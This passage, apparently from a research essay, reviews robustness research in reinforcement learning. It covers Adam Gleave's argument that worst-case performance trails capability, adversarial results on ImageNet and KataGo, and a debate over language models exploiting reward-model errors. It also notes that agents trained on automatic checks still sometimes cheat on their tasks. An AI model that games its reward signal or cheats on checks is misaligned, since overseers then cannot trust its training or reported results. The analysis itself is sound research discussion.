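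These totals are a poor measure of robustness research in RL. The 50 or so papers on attacks and defences in Demontis and colleagues' survey amount to about 0.6% of the 8,309 RL papers that BellardiaLemonus counted from 2000 to 2020. The forecast for RL papers in 2021 was too high by about 600, or 12 times the number of papers in the survey. Work on attacks and defences could have doubled or stopped that year without visibly changing the total.

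The total can also rise for reasons unrelated to robustness. Papers that use RL to improve a language model's mathematics or to train a robot to walk faster all count as RL papers. If RL output grows by 21% a year while the share on robustness stays at 0.6%, the number of robustness papers also grows by 21% a year, but robustness remains as neglected as before. The safety question has a similar limitation, since most interpretability work concerns neither attacks nor changed conditions. A question about the share of RL papers that test robustness would be more informative than either, but Metaculus would need an agreed way to classify the papers.

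### Whether robustness will catch up with capability

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (March 2023), Adam Gleave of FAR.AI argued that worst-case performance, on the inputs an attacker would choose, would probably keep trailing average performance, on the inputs a system normally receives. Many safety researchers had assumed that worst-case performance would improve along with average performance as systems became more capable.

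Part of the evidence came from image classifiers. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the best ordinary classifier was right 91.0% of the time. One of the best classifiers defended against attack was provably right on 77.8% of photographs even if they were altered very slightly. When the alterations could be three times as large, still too small for a person to see, that figure fell to 54.6%, which was lower than AlexNet's accuracy on unaltered photographs in 2012. Without an attack, the defended classifier was right only 84% of the time, a level that ordinary classifiers had reached four years earlier. Gleave calls this loss a "robustness tax". If it persists, developers who want the most capable system at any given time will tend to choose a less robust one.

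The KataGo results, the other main evidence, showed that superhuman skill did not remove the weakness. Gleave added that no machine learning system performing a non-trivial task was known to have withstood a well-resourced attack.

Gleave estimated the probabilities that the problem would be solved before or after transformative AI (AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did).

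| Outcome | Gleave's probability |
|---|---|
| Solved before transformative AI | 20% |
| Solved after transformative AI | 45% |
| Never solved | 35% |

Robustness counts as "solved" here if nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if smaller failures remain possible. Gleave thought a later solution was most likely because much more money would depend on robust systems by then and AI could do part of the research. Cryptography offered a hopeful precedent. Experts broke one cipher after another for decades, but the standard adopted in 2001 is still believed to be secure in practice. Gleave also gave a high chance of no solution because progress in machine learning helps attackers as well as defenders.

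Gleave's practical worry was more about training than about outside attackers. He expected a system in training to exploit the errors of whatever AI system supervised it, as language models had exploited errors in Gao and colleagues' reward models. He therefore wanted training methods that still work when the supervisor has flaws.

A critic replied in the discussion of the essay that ordinary training from human feedback already tolerates such flaws. The reward model only needs to be right about the answers the language model is giving now, and a penalty on moving too far from the starting model keeps those answers similar to ones the reward model has seen. When the language model exploits an error in the reward model, people see the bad answers, mark them down and retrain the reward model. On this view, a fragile reward model just means that developers need more human judgements, and larger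 models had so far needed fewer.

Gleave accepted much of this for the simplest form of the method, but thought the number of judgements could matter a lot. Suppose a reward model has 1,000 errors a language model could exploit. If each round of feedback corrects half of the remaining errors, ten rounds leave about one. If each round corrects only the error people have just seen, removing them all takes 1,000 rounds. KataGo's trouble with rings looks more like the second case. Human feedback also fails when the answers are too complicated for people to judge. Gleave expected commercial pressure to push developers towards cheaper and less reliable rewards.

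The critic noted that some newer methods train directly on human comparisons, so they have no separate reward model to exploit. Gleave suspected that these methods would hide the problem rather than remove it. Rafailov and colleagues later found overoptimisation in them too, which supports his suspicion.

Other evidence supports the critic. Companies have trained widely used chatbots with human feedback despite errors in reward models, and a developer who stops training early enough can keep most of the gain. According to Aouad and colleagues' analysis, collecting more human data helps only slowly, but fresh judgements of the model's latest answers, which the critic's argument relies on, may help more than would be expected from their figures.

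Since then, developers have moved much of their RL to tasks with automatic checks, where no person looks at each answer. The critic had said that if human feedback proved too expensive, developers might turn to cheaper, less safe methods, such as heavy training on automated outcomes. Automatic checks also work very well for mathematics and code, so their adoption does not show that human feedback failed. But much of current training now lacks the human feedback that the critic's argument treated as a safeguard, and agents trained this way still sometimes cheat on their tasks.

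The evidence mostly supports Gleave on the broader claim about worst-case performance. New attacks beat all three of the defences that Tseng and colleagues tried in Go, and the CIFAR-10 robustness record has barely moved while scores on mathematics have risen sharply. Over a longer period, however, robustness on CIFAR-10 has improved. Mądry and colleagues' best network kept 46% accuracy under attack in 2017, and the best network in 2024 kept 74% under stricter testing. Ordinary accuracy had little room left to rise, so the gap between average and worst-case performance there narrowed by more than 20 points.
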